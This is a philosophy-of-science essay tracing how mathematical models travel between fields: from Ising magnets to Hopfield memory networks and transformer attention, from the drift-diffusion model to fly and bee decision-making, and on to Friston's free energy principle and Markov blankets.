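This small network is mathematically a magnet. If we count each unit as "up" when it agrees with the pattern, all the couplings become +¼ and the pattern becomes the state in which every spin is up. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, makes this point about any Hopfield network with a single stored pattern. The magnet's other resting state, with every spin down, corresponds to the pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is as stable as the pattern although nobody stored it.

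To store several patterns, the network adds together the couplings for each one. When the network is in one of the stored patterns, that pattern pushes every unit towards its correct value with a strength of about 1. The other patterns add random interference of about √((K − 1)/N), for K patterns and N units. (With Hopfield's ones and zeros, the interference is about 1.4 times as large.) In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half ended up with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns.

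He also started a network of 30 units, with five stored patterns, from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning.

### What Hopfield had to change

The valleys of a spin glass are in random places, but a memory has to hold particular things. Knuuttila and Loettgers explain that Hopfield solved this problem with a rule from neuroscience. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Hopfield's method of multiplying the two neurons' values in a pattern does roughly this, though it also strengthens the connection when both are silent.

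The other addition was a dynamics, a rule for how the network's state changes over time. Physicists used the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model to calculate averages over all states at a given temperature, but Hopfield needed to know which state a network would reach from a particular starting point. *Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) reports that he first experimented with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but could not find rules that led to stored states. He then let the units update one at a time, in random order, by the rule in the example. Physicists already used this rule to describe how a magnet settles at zero temperature.

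The energy can never rise under this rule, provided that J_ij equals J_ji. When a unit flips, the energy changes by minus the unit's input times the change in its value. The rule gives the input and the change the same sign, so the flip cannot raise the energy. Without symmetry, there may be no such energy. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1, and they update in turn, they cycle endlessly through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

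Real neurons do not have symmetric connections, since one neuron may act on another that has no connection back to it. Hopfield knew this and tested a network in which each pair of units was connected in only one direction. It made more mistakes but still settled into stable states. With entirely random connections, the network usually settled too, but sometimes it repeated a short cycle or wandered among a few similar states. Much of the network's behaviour therefore does not depend on the symmetry that the proof requires.

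Temperature is harder to find in a brain. Physicists later added it to the model as a measure of how often a unit departs from the rule, and neurons are noisy. But we can measure a magnet's temperature with a thermometer, whereas for a brain we would have to choose the value that makes the model fit. Knuuttila and Loettgers say that neither temperature nor phase transitions (abrupt changes such as the loss of magnetism on heating) correspond to anything measurable in a network of neurons.

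The word "energy" also changed its meaning. Springs, circuits and magnets all store energy measured in joules, and a magnet gives off heat as its spins settle. E in Hopfield's network has only the form of an energy, so we can't infer from its fall from 0 to −1.5 how much sugar a brain burns while remembering. This makes the analogy between magnet and memory formal, by the definitions in the first section.

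If the model stores too many patterns, it loses all of them, not just the newest, which would be strange in a person. Hopfield could prevent this by limiting how strong a connection can become, so that old memories fade as new ones arrive. This fading is more lifelike, but the limit is an extra assumption with no counterpart in the theory of magnets.

### Why the transfer worked, and for whom

Others had compared neurons with magnets before Hopfield. In 1954, B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley suggested that interactions among neurons might resemble the atomic interactions that produce cooperative behaviour. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, almost none of these early attempts produced a workable model. Hopfield's did because he adapted the magnet model rather than copying it directly. He kept the idea of cooperation, in which many simple parts produce a result that none produces alone,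 and the formula for the energy with its many valleys, but he replaced the couplings and the dynamics.

The case supports Knuuttila and Loettgers's view that scientists do not reuse a template just because its equations are easy to solve. Calculations with the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model were extremely difficult, and when parts of it moved to neuroscience, physicists were still arguing about whether some results were artefacts of the method. But they acknowledge that Hopfield made his network's connections symmetric mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

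Hopfield justified the analogy by arguing that some behaviour depends little on the details of the parts. Sound waves require atoms to collide, he wrote, but any reasonable force between the atoms will do. He hoped that memory would depend as little on the details of neurons. For fluids and magnets near their critical points, renormalisation shows which details stop mattering and why. Hopfield's support was weaker and came from a handful of simulations in which he changed one assumption at a time. Making the connections one-way, or keeping only their signs, did limited damage. This is good evidence that the model is robust to those changes, but real neurons differ from it in many other ways at once.

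Loettgers (2007), in *Getting Abstract Mathematical Models in Touch with Nature*, found that Hopfield's model became an active subject in theoretical physics and engineering but not in neuroscience, where researchers said it had lost touch with the biological system it was meant to describe. In another article, *The Hopfield model and its role in the development of synthetic biology*, Loettgers attributes much of the difference to working habits, since mathematical models are common in physics, whereas experiments drive neurobiology. Even within physics, descriptions of the model differ in emphasis. A profile on the website of ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, calls it a "breakthrough contribution to neurobiology", while Physics Today wrote in 2024, after Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, that he had aimed more at simplicity than at biological realism.

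The neuroscientists' complaint about the 1982 model was fair, but one of the model's ideas has found support in neuroscience. In a variant called a ring attractor, the valleys join into a continuous circular groove, so the network can hold a direction instead of one of several separate memories. Bialek points out that neurons in the fly's central complex, which tracks the fly's heading, behave as a ring attractor should and are arranged in a ring. This is evidence that some brains store information in self-sustaining patterns of activity, but it does not support symmetric connections or Hebb's rule, since a ring attractor does not need the couplings that Hopfield used.

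### The same equation as a summary of recordings

In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues used the Ising formula on real neurons in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded from the retinas of salamanders and guinea pigs, divided time into slices of 20 milliseconds, and noted which cells in groups of ten fired in each slice. They then looked for the least structured set of probabilities that still gave the right firing rate for each cell and the right correlation for each pair. The mathematics allows only one form,

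P(s) ∝ exp(Σ h_i s_i + ½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j),

where h_i adjusts how often cell i fires. This is the probability of a state in an Ising magnet, with the temperature absorbed into the constants.

Ten cells have 1,024 possible firing patterns. The formula has only 55 adjustable constants, one for each cell and one for each of the 45 pairs, yet it accounted for about 90% of the correlation within the groups. This wasn't guaranteed, because the ten cells could have had correlations that don't show up in any pair, such as three cells that rarely all fire at once.

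But J_ij now reflects the correlation between two cells, not the strength of a connection. Suppose that two cells each fire in half of the time slices and agree in 60% of them. Then J is ½ ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.2. It has this value whether the first cell excites the second, the second excites the first, or both respond to the same spot of light. A correlation has no direction, so J_ij equals J_ji by definition rather than as an idealisation.

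The formula based on pairs may also fit well partly because three or more cells rarely fire together. If ten independent cells each fire in 2% of the slices, three or more fire together in fewer than one slice in a thousand, so errors in predicting those events would barely affect the fit. But such events are more common in a retina, where cells are not independent, and later studies got good fits with larger groups and in the cortex. Even so, a good fit to ten cells is limited evidence about a whole brain.

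The formula alone does not establish a mechanism. The *Boltzmann machine*, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues developed from Hopfield's network, is an artificial network that learns by adjusting the couplings in the same formula. Bialek, one of the researchers on the retina study, recalls that Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski were delighted in 2006 at the thought that real brains might be Boltzmann machines after all. Bialek calls this a bit of an extrapolation. That seems right, because the retina study did not test the machine's hidden units or its learning rule, which are two of its essential features.

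### From stored patterns to attention

Hopfield's network holds few memories because the stored patterns interfere with each other. When patterns are stored as described above, the network's energy is, apart from constants, minus the sum of the squared matches between the current state and each stored pattern. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with steeper functions, which make the best match count for far more than the rest. With a cube, the number of patterns the network can hold grows as N² instead of N. Others then showed that with an exponential it grows as 2^(N/2).

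Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to units that can take any value. Call the current state q and the stored patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, all of them lists of numbers. The update is

q_new = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with w_i = e^(β x_i·q) / Σ_j e^(β x_j·q).

Here x_i·q measures how well the pattern x_i matches the state q. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Engineers call the formula for them *softmax*, and it has the same form as the probabilities of states in a magnet, with β in place of 1/kT. In matrix notation the update is q_new = X softmax(βXᵀq).

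In a small example, the stored patterns are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the starting state is (1, 0, −1, −1), with the second entry missing. The matches are 3 and 1. If β is 2, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and one update gives (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), which is nearly the first pattern. If β is ½, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and one update gives a blend, (1, 0.46, −0.46, −1). Further updates then move slowly towards the average of the two patterns, (1, 0, 0, −1), which is neither of the stored patterns.

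Attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information between pieces of a text. For each piece, the network computes three lists of numbers, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares one piece's query with the keys of the pieces available to it, turns the matches into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state, and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, the weights are exactly the same as in the Hopfield update. If the values are also the same as the keys, the results are identical too. A transformer generally computes its values separately, which amounts to one more multiplication after the update.

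This is a mathematical proof, so it holds for every transformer with standard attention, whatever the network has learned. It also lets researchers use results about one system to study the other. For example, Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update retrieves a pattern almost perfectly if it differs enough from the others.

The shared mathematics doesn't prove that attention retrieves memories, because that depends on the keys and queries, as the example with two values of β shows. When Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a language model from 2018, they counted how many pieces of text made up 90% of the weight in each attention head (a separate unit of attention within a layer). For many heads in the lower layers, the count was more than half of the text, so these heads computed something close to an overall average. Many heads in the higher layers averaged over part of the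 text. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats this tendency to mix patterns as a drawback of softmax and proposes alternatives that can retrieve a pattern exactly.

The update can also be interpreted as a way of smoothing data, which is not normally considered a form of recall. Statisticians have long smoothed data with weighted averages in which nearby points count for more, and if all the key vectors have the same length, softmax gives the weights used in one standard method.

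Even when a head does retrieve one item, that item is "stored" only in an unusual sense. The patterns are keys that the network has just computed from the current text, and they don't affect its response to an unrelated text. A language model's weights hold what it retains from training. According to *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, researchers also use "associative memory" for those retained associations, which they think the weights store as sums of products of paired lists. That is much closer to Hopfield's rule for storing patterns, but it concerns a different part of the model from the one in the proof.

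The equivalence has been useful for designing networks. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) shows that ordinary attention is a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. Keeping the variable that drops out in this limit gives a new kind of attention, in which layers share information about their matches. Transformers that used it had better-behaved attention weights. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) brings back temperature by adding random noise to the update, which then produces new samples instead of only retrieving stored patterns.

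The memory interpretation doesn't automatically extend to the rest of the transformer. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) also treats other parts of a layer as steps that lower an energy, but it calls the link to memory "unclear" for one of the energies it considers.

The proof also doesn't make transformers more like brains. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) rates the biological basis of various artificial networks. It classes the interpretation of attention as a Hopfield network as a "functional analogy" to memory in the cortex, because nobody derived the design from a specific biological mechanism. It rates the biological basis for learning as "none". In Hopfield's network, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas training a transformer adjusts every weight according to the error in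 the whole network's output.

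## If one model fits people and fruit flies, do flies decide?

When Hopfield turned an equation for magnets into a model of memory, he gave its symbols new meanings. Neuroscientists who fitted a model of human choice to fruit flies kept the original meanings of its symbols and wrote that the flies gather evidence and decide. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that words like "decide" mean the same for flies as for people. Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, replies that the shared model is weak evidence that flies decide at all.

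### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose you have to say whether a cloud of flickering dots is moving left or right. At any moment some dots happen to move the wrong way, so looking longer makes your answer more reliable. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a number x, which starts at zero, represents the balance of evidence so far. Evidence for the correct answer pushes x up at an average rate v, the drift, while random noise pushes it up or down. You give the correct answer if x reaches a before −a, and the wrong answer if it reaches −a first. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the process to a tug-of-war.

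If σ² is the strength of the noise (the variance it adds to x per unit of time), the share of correct answers P and the mean decision time T are

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2av/σ²)) and T = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²),

where tanh z is (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)). With σ² = 1, this gives:

| Task | v | a | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easier | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| harder | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| easier, with more caution | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

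Weaker evidence makes people slower and less accurate. Someone who waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. The total response time is T plus the time it takes to see the dots and press a button.

Psychologists use the model to find out why someone is slow. A tired person might take in evidence slowly, demand more of it, or be slow to press the button, and each affects speed and errors differently. Ohio State University's *Diffusion Model* lists applications to ageing, sleep deprivation, and anxiety and depression, among others.

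### Flies between two smells

In *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila* (2014), DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck tested whether fruit flies show the same pattern. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2018), a later paper from the same laboratory by Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues, describes the task. The researchers used electric shocks to train flies to avoid a chemical at a concentration of 20 parts per million. Each fly then walked in a narrow chamber with that concentration at one end and a weaker one, between 2 and 18 parts per million, at the other. The two streams of air met in a zone 7 millimetres wide, and the time a fly spent there counted as its reaction time.

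A fly can easily tell 2 from 20 parts per million but has trouble telling 18 from 20. DasGupta told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the flies took about 1.5 seconds over easy choices and up to 3 seconds over difficult ones. They also made more mistakes on difficult choices, and the drift-diffusion model fitted both their speed and their accuracy. Groschner and colleagues estimate that the flies spent about 1.3 seconds of each reaction time on things other than deciding, mostly walking. That leaves roughly 0.2 seconds for an easy decision and up to 1.7 seconds for a hard one.

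Flies with a mutation in a gene called *FoxP* took longer to choose than normal flies, especially when the choice was difficult, but were no more accurate. DasGupta and colleagues produced the same delay by reducing the gene's activity in one small group of brain cells. Gero Miesenböck, who runs the laboratory, said in ENN's *Are fruit flies smarter than we thought?* that the flies have "a surprising mental capacity".

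### Figdor's case for taking "decide" literally

In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor explains that scientists now write in peer-reviewed journals that flies and plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. Her view, *Literalism*, is that scientists mean these verbs literally and use them for the same capacities that people have.

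Her argument centers on mathematical models, which she holds are science's best means of finding real similarities because a model can fit two things that look nothing alike to us. The drift-diffusion model, which describes how people decide, also fits flies. In a review of the book, also titled *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova explains the next step as an inference to the best explanation. It is simpler to suppose that the parts of the model stand for the same things in people and flies than for different things. If so, anyone who denies that flies decide needs scientific evidence, not just a sense that the idea is odd.

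Figdor compares this with what happened to words for materials. People once recognised gold by its look and feel. Chemists later discovered what gold is, and fool's gold didn't count even though it looked like gold. Figdor thinks psychological words are now changing in the same way. We learned what deciding is from our own case, just as we learned what seeing is, but nobody denies that a mantis shrimp sees just because its eyes are so unlike ours.

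Under Literalism, "flies decide" is meant literally but can still be false. Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, allows that such statements may all be "bad science" and that perhaps only humans have psychological properties. Literalism also doesn't require flies to have every psychological property that people have. Figdor thinks that advances in artificial intelligence may eventually extend psychological words beyond living things.

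Some people would say that "decide" is a technical term when scientists use it for flies, and refers only to a pattern of behaviour. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, asks why deciding should be only behaviour in flies but something more in people. This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for the distinction is that flies aren't human, but it doesn't show that flies and people have the same capacity. She relies on the model to show that.

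### Traffic, gold and a body of water

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, points out that equations for fluids can predict the flow of cars on a road. This works because neither cars nor water appears from nowhere or vanishes, so whatever enters a stretch and doesn't leave it builds up there. Nobody concludes from this that traffic is a liquid, so Drayson asks why we should conclude from the drift-diffusion model that flies are deciders.

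Figdor can answer with her view that verbs, as words for activities, extend to new things more easily than nouns, as words for objects. Traffic isn't a liquid, but few people would call "the traffic is flowing" false or even metaphorical. But "flow" extends easily because it implies very little about what is moving. Figdor would have to show that "decide" implies as little about what is deciding.

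Drayson also objects that the model never showed that *people* decide. Psychologists assumed this when they developed the model, just as physicists who study fluids assume that liquids are fluid. If a good fit isn't our evidence that people decide, it is unclear why it should be evidence that flies do. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, raises a similar problem and quotes Figdor's own remark that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". In his view, the model can at most show how flies decide, once we have granted that they do.

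Figdor could reply that chemists also began with lumps that everyone already called gold. This didn't matter, because they went on to discover what made those lumps gold. Gold's atomic number accounts for its density, colour and chemical behaviour, but the drift-diffusion model accounts for much less of what people call deciding. It covers speed and accuracy in choices between two given options, but not how someone comes to consider a change of career. Smortchkova notes that the model was already a highly abstract version of human deciding before anyone applied it to another species.

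Drayson also thinks Figdor ignores contrary evidence. Other models of deciding include steps such as identifying a goal, retrieving options from long-term memory and choosing a rule for comparing them, and still others describe activity in a part of the primate cortex. According to Drayson, nobody has successfully applied these models to flies, which lack the necessary reasoning skills or brain structures. Figdor answers that such models take humans as the standard. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of humans, and that models of information processing don't require a brain.

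This objection doesn't rule out that flies decide. People don't retrieve options from long-term memory when they judge which way dots are moving, yet psychologists call that judgement a decision. The models with more steps therefore describe only some human decisions, and their failure in flies shows only that flies don't deliberate. Pigeons also lack the primate cortical area, yet Drayson accepts that the drift-diffusion model predicts their decisions.

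Drayson's most useful point is that a model can play two roles in Figdor's argument. Usually, Figdor treats a good fit as evidence that flies decide, and other evidence could outweigh it. At times, though, she suggests that the model determines what "decide" refers to. Anything the model fits would then decide by definition, and we would learn about our use of a word from the experiment on flies.

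Figdor discusses a body of water that fits the model. She says the fit would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but that we would have "legitimate scientific reasons" to deny that it does. So she can't be treating the model as a definition of decision-making here. Drayson adds that if we may deny that water makes decisions even though it fits the model, we may do the same for flies.

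One such body of water is a thin tube of water, open at both ends, with a slow current to the right. A speck of dust starts in the middle. Water molecules knock it about at random while the current carries it along. The two formulas above give the chance that the speck leaves at the right-hand end and the average time it takes to leave.

One reason to deny that the speck decides, or that the water around it does, is that neither exit is correct. We can call the right-hand end "correct" to use the formula, but nothing in the tube depends on that label. For the fly, the shocks made one smell the wrong one to approach, and the fly uses what it learned from them. Figdor could accept this reason because it doesn't take humans as the standard. But the reason concerns the construal, or what the symbols stand for, and the equation is the same for the speck and the fly. She would therefore have to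 concede that the equation alone can't justify applying the word "decide" to flies.

### What the response times leave open

The dispute is easier to settle if deciding is a functional kind, as "damped oscillator" is. A fly with the right organisation could then decide without a cortex or anything like human experience. Figdor takes the model's fit as evidence that flies have this organisation. Drayson points out that a quantitative model of this sort describes only how certain quantities are related and leaves out causes. They disagree about whether matching response times can establish a shared organisation.

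Accuracy and average response time alone can't show that a fly adds up evidence. The fly could instead wait for one whiff strong enough to act on. If, in the easier task, strong whiffs pointing the right way arrive at random at a rate of 1.157 per unit of time and misleading ones at 0.157, the first strong whiff is correct in 88% of cases and arrives after 0.76 units on average. If the rates are 0.791 and 0.291 in the harder task, the fly is correct 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units on average. The drift-diffusion model, which does add up evidence, gives the same figures.

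The full spread of times could still distinguish the waiting fly from the drift-diffusion model. In the easier task, about 12% of the fly's choices would come within the first 0.1 units, compared with about 0.5% in the drift-diffusion model, where evidence takes time to build up. But the measured reaction times include walking, and variation in walking speed blurs the difference. O'Connell and colleagues (2018) note that even models that do accumulate evidence can predict similar choices while assuming "fundamentally different mechanisms".

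Groschner and colleagues looked for the process itself by recording the voltage in a type of cell that numbers only about 160 among the fly's 100,000 neurons. At rest, the voltage in these cells is about 8 millivolts below the level at which they fire. Each incoming signal raises it slightly, and it takes between 4 and 30 signals to reach that level. The voltage climbed fast when the researchers changed the smell sharply, but after a slight change it rose unevenly and the cell fired later. The average time to the first firing matched the flies' average decision time at every level of difficulty.

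The researchers also manipulated Shal, a potassium channel that makes it harder for signals to add up in these cells. Extra Shal in the cells made normal flies as slow as the mutants, and interfering with Shal made the mutants as fast as normal flies.

The mutants provided a more precise test. Their reaction times implied a drift about 0.53 times the normal one. By the formulas above, that reduction alone would lower accuracy from 88% to 74% in the easier task, but these mutants were as accurate as normal flies. In the model, accuracy stays the same only if the noise falls by the same factor as the drift. In the recordings, the voltage noise in the mutants' cells was 0.52 times normal. As with Maxwell's speed of light, two different measurements gave nearly the same number, although here the estimate from reaction times depends on the drift-diffusion model being right.

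These results are good evidence that flies accumulate evidence to a threshold. But the researchers compared averages, because they couldn't record the voltage while a fly was choosing, and they acknowledge that other cells may also accumulate evidence. The role of *FoxP* is less certain. *Identification of FoxP circuits involved in locomotion and object fixation in Drosophila* (Palazzo, Rass and Brembs, 2020) found no sign that the gene is active in the part of the brain that contains these cells. The experiments that added Shal to normal flies don't depend on whether *FoxP* is active there.

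In mammals, most researchers have looked for accumulating evidence in firing rates that rise before a choice. In the fly, evidence seems to accumulate in a neuron's voltage before the neuron fires. It is therefore plausible that flies and people share a mechanism if we define its parts as incoming evidence, a running total and a threshold, but not if we define them as kinds of neural activity.

Drayson was right that the 2014 fit did not show how flies choose, but she doesn't discuss the 2018 recordings, which are much stronger evidence. It seems reasonable to say that flies decide, if deciding means gathering evidence about a difference that matters to the animal and acting when there is enough of it. Whether deciding in the everyday sense requires more depends partly on what the word means. García Rodríguez suggests that psychological words, unlike "gold", may have no fixed core and may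 apply to anything that has some of a loose set of features. Flies would then be deciders, though less typical ones than people.

### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee swarm is a harder test of the idea that organisation is what matters, because its parts are whole animals. In spring, several thousand bees leave their hive with the queen and gather nearby, while a few hundred scouts among them look for a new home. A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to the site.

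In the Usher–McClelland model of decisions in primate brains, two populations of neurons each accumulate evidence for one option. Each population gradually loses activity and inhibits the other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. If the loss and the inhibition are equally strong, they cancel out in the difference between the two populations' activity, and that difference follows the drift-diffusion model.

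Researchers already knew that swarms have competing populations of scouts and a threshold. Seeley and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, looked for the mutual inhibition because it was important in models of the brain. Nobody yet knew whether swarms had it, so in Hesse's terms it belonged to the neutral analogy.

Researchers put two swarms of bees, one at a time, on an island without natural nesting holes and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. A bee can send a *stop signal* by butting a dancing scout with its head and buzzing briefly, and a scout that receives enough of these signals stops dancing. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their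 own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to fly, dancers received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, so the scouts were now stopping dances for both boxes.

Two other swarms had only one box to consider. If stop signals mainly inhibit rivals, they should be rarer when there are no rivals. During the choice, 26% of dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. Four swarms are a small sample, but the researchers saw individual bees behave as the model required.

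A simple version of their equations shows why it matters which dancers receive the signals. For two equally good boxes, let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each, and U the share still uncommitted. Then

A′ = gU − hA + rAU − sAB and B′ = gU − hB + rBU − sAB,

where A′ and B′ are rates of change, g is the rate at which scouts find a box themselves, h the rate at which they lose interest, r the strength of recruitment by dancing, and s the strength of the stop signals. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

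(A − B)′ = (rU − h)(A − B).

The stop signals have dropped out, but they still affect the result because they increase U. Let g be 0.05, h be 0.25 and r be 1. Without stop signals, an evenly split swarm settles with 22% of its scouts uncommitted, which makes rU − h negative, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays deadlocked. If s is 2, 56% are uncommitted and rU − h is about 0.31, so even a tiny lead grows. If scouts also stopped dancers for their own box, this would subtract s(A + B) from the growth rate and the deadlock would return.

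Seeley and colleagues found all three results in their own models. When each side sends the other enough stop signals, the swarm chooses at random between equal sites, and if one site is sufficiently better, the swarm is expected to choose it. A swarm that failed to agree might never leave, or might struggle to stay together in flight.

This is strong evidence for a same-mechanism claim at the level of populations. But the comparison is with models of the primate brain, so it can be no better than those models. In the fly, unlike in the swarm, the corresponding inhibition is still a conjecture. Groschner and colleagues found cells that respond to a rise in the smell and others that respond to a fall. They suggest that the two groups compete, but they did not observe one inhibiting the other.

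The swarm also shows that fitting the drift-diffusion formulas is a poor test of whether something decides. In that model, the drift stays the same however large the lead is, but in a swarm with enough stop signals, being ahead helps an option get further ahead. The speck of dust therefore fits the formulas better than the swarm does, though only the swarm gathers information about its options and acts on the result. If deciding is a functional kind, Figdor has good reason to say that swarms literally decide. That would not imply that a swarm has experiences or thinks about its options.

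## Does an organism infer because its equations can be read as inference?

The drift-diffusion model could have failed to fit the flies, and the bees could have butted dancers for both boxes alike. No such result could have counted against the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed as a theory of the brain and later extended to all living things and beyond. Its mathematics covers anything that persists and stays distinct from its surroundings, and describes it as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Some supporters conclude that organisms really do infer, but critics answer that a way of writing equations can't show this.

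### Surprise and free energy

The *surprise* of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, and doesn't refer to a feeling. A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. Surprise depends on the system. A fish is much less likely than a cat to be on dry land, so being there has a higher surprise for the fish.

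Surprise can be hard to calculate, because an observation may have many hidden causes and we have to add up its probability under all of them. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of knocking on a watermelon to judge whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 80% of ripe ones and 20% of unripe ones sound resonant. A resonant sound then has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69, and anyone who hears it should be 80% sure that the melon is ripe.

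Now let q be a guess at how probable "ripe" and "unripe" are after the knock. The *variational free energy* of the guess is

F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x, y)],

where x is the hidden state, y is the sound and p(x, y) is the probability of both together. If we guess 50% for "ripe", F is 0.92. If we guess 80%, the right answer, F is 0.69, the same as the surprise. No guess gives a lower value, because F equals the surprise plus a measure of how far the guess is from the right answer, and that measure is never negative. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise. We can find the right answer by adjusting the guess until F stops falling, without working out the surprise first. Nobody needs this trick for two possible states, but with millions of them the direct sum is often out of reach.

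A better guess can lower F only to the level of the surprise. To lower F further, an organism has to act to get a different observation. In Friston's theory of *active inference*, an organism does both, improving its guesses by perceiving and changing what it senses by acting.

An organism that stays alive keeps to a small fraction of its possible states, such as those with a body temperature near 37 °C. Random disturbances would soon scatter it across the rest, so something must keep pushing it back towards the states where it spends most of its time. Those states have low surprise by definition, so whatever persists behaves, on average, as if it were minimising its surprise. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) call the underlying idea a truism, that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average".

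### A bead in a bowl

The simplest case is a microscopic plastic bead in water. A laser beam pulls it towards a centre, like a marble in a bowl, while water molecules knock it about. Let x be its distance from the centre in micrometres. Suppose that the pull alone would move it at −2x micrometres per second, and that the knocks make it diffuse with a strength D of 0.5 square micrometres per second. If we record its position for long enough, we get a bell curve,

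p(x) ∝ e^(−2x²),

with a standard deviation of half a micrometre. The surprise of a position is therefore 2x² plus a constant, and its slope is 4x. Half of that slope is 2x, so

drift = −2x = −D × (slope of the surprise).

At 1 micrometre from the centre, for example, the surprise is 2 units higher than at the centre and its slope is 4, and the bead drifts back at 2 micrometres per second. The rewriting is exact for a bowl of any shape. With potential energy U, temperature T and friction γ, the distribution is proportional to e^(−U/kT), as it was for the states of a magnet. D is kT/γ, so the temperature cancels and leaves the ordinary drift, −(1/γ) dU/dx.

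The rewriting is useful to physicists. If they know D, they can work out the force on a bead by recording where it spends its time, which is one way to calibrate a laser trap. But the physicist is the one inferring something here. The new equation doesn't predict anything about the bead that the old one didn't, and it can't explain why the bead returns to the centre, because the force makes the outer positions improbable. The description would also fit any bead. In a stiffer trap, surprise would rise more steeply from the centre, and the bead would still drift down it. If someone stirred the water so that the bead tended to circle, its drift would gain a part that runs along lines of equal surprise, and the rest would still point downhill.

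In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) take the same step for a particle coupled to its surroundings and then replace surprise with free energy. They call the move "seemingly vacuous" but value it for the interpretations it allows.

So far the bead has nothing to infer, because its equation contains no hidden state and no guess. We can add a hidden state by slowly moving the centre of the trap. The bead follows, so its position becomes a rough estimate of where the centre is. In this sense, which the 2022 paper calls "very trivial", anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it.

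### Cat, movement, alarm

The theory also needs something that separates the inferring thing from what it infers. Judea Pearl introduced the idea of a *Markov blanket* in 1988 for reasoning with networks of probabilities. In an example that Bruineberg and colleagues adapt from Pearl, a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement can set off an alarm:

cat → movement → alarm

Suppose that the cat comes on one night in five. There is movement on 90% of the nights with the cat and 10% of the others, and the alarm rings on 95% of the nights with movement and 1% of those without. The alarm therefore rings on 86% of the nights with the cat and only 10% of the others, so knowing whether the cat came helps us a lot in predicting the alarm. But once we know that something moved, the chance that the alarm rang is 95% whether or not the cat came.

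Movement is therefore the alarm's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes everything else in the model irrelevant to the alarm. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, if a power surge can also set off the alarm, the surge belongs to the blanket of "movement". Surges and movement are unrelated, but once we know the alarm is ringing, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

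In the language of the free energy principle, the cat is *external*, the alarm is *internal* and the movement is the blanket between them. For each state of the blanket, the theory pairs the average internal state with the average external state. When something moves, the alarm rings with a probability of 95% and the cat is there with a probability of 69%. We can therefore read the first figure as encoding a 69% belief in the cat. (The full theory also covers change over time and lets the internal states act on the external ones.)

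Now suppose the cat starts coming twice as often. The probability of a cat, given movement, rises to 86%. The alarm hasn't changed and still rings on 95% of the nights with movement, but according to the pairing it now has a stronger belief. That belief comes from our table of probabilities, because the alarm has no record of how often the cat comes. If an animal had learned the cat's habits, something inside it would have changed too.

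### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

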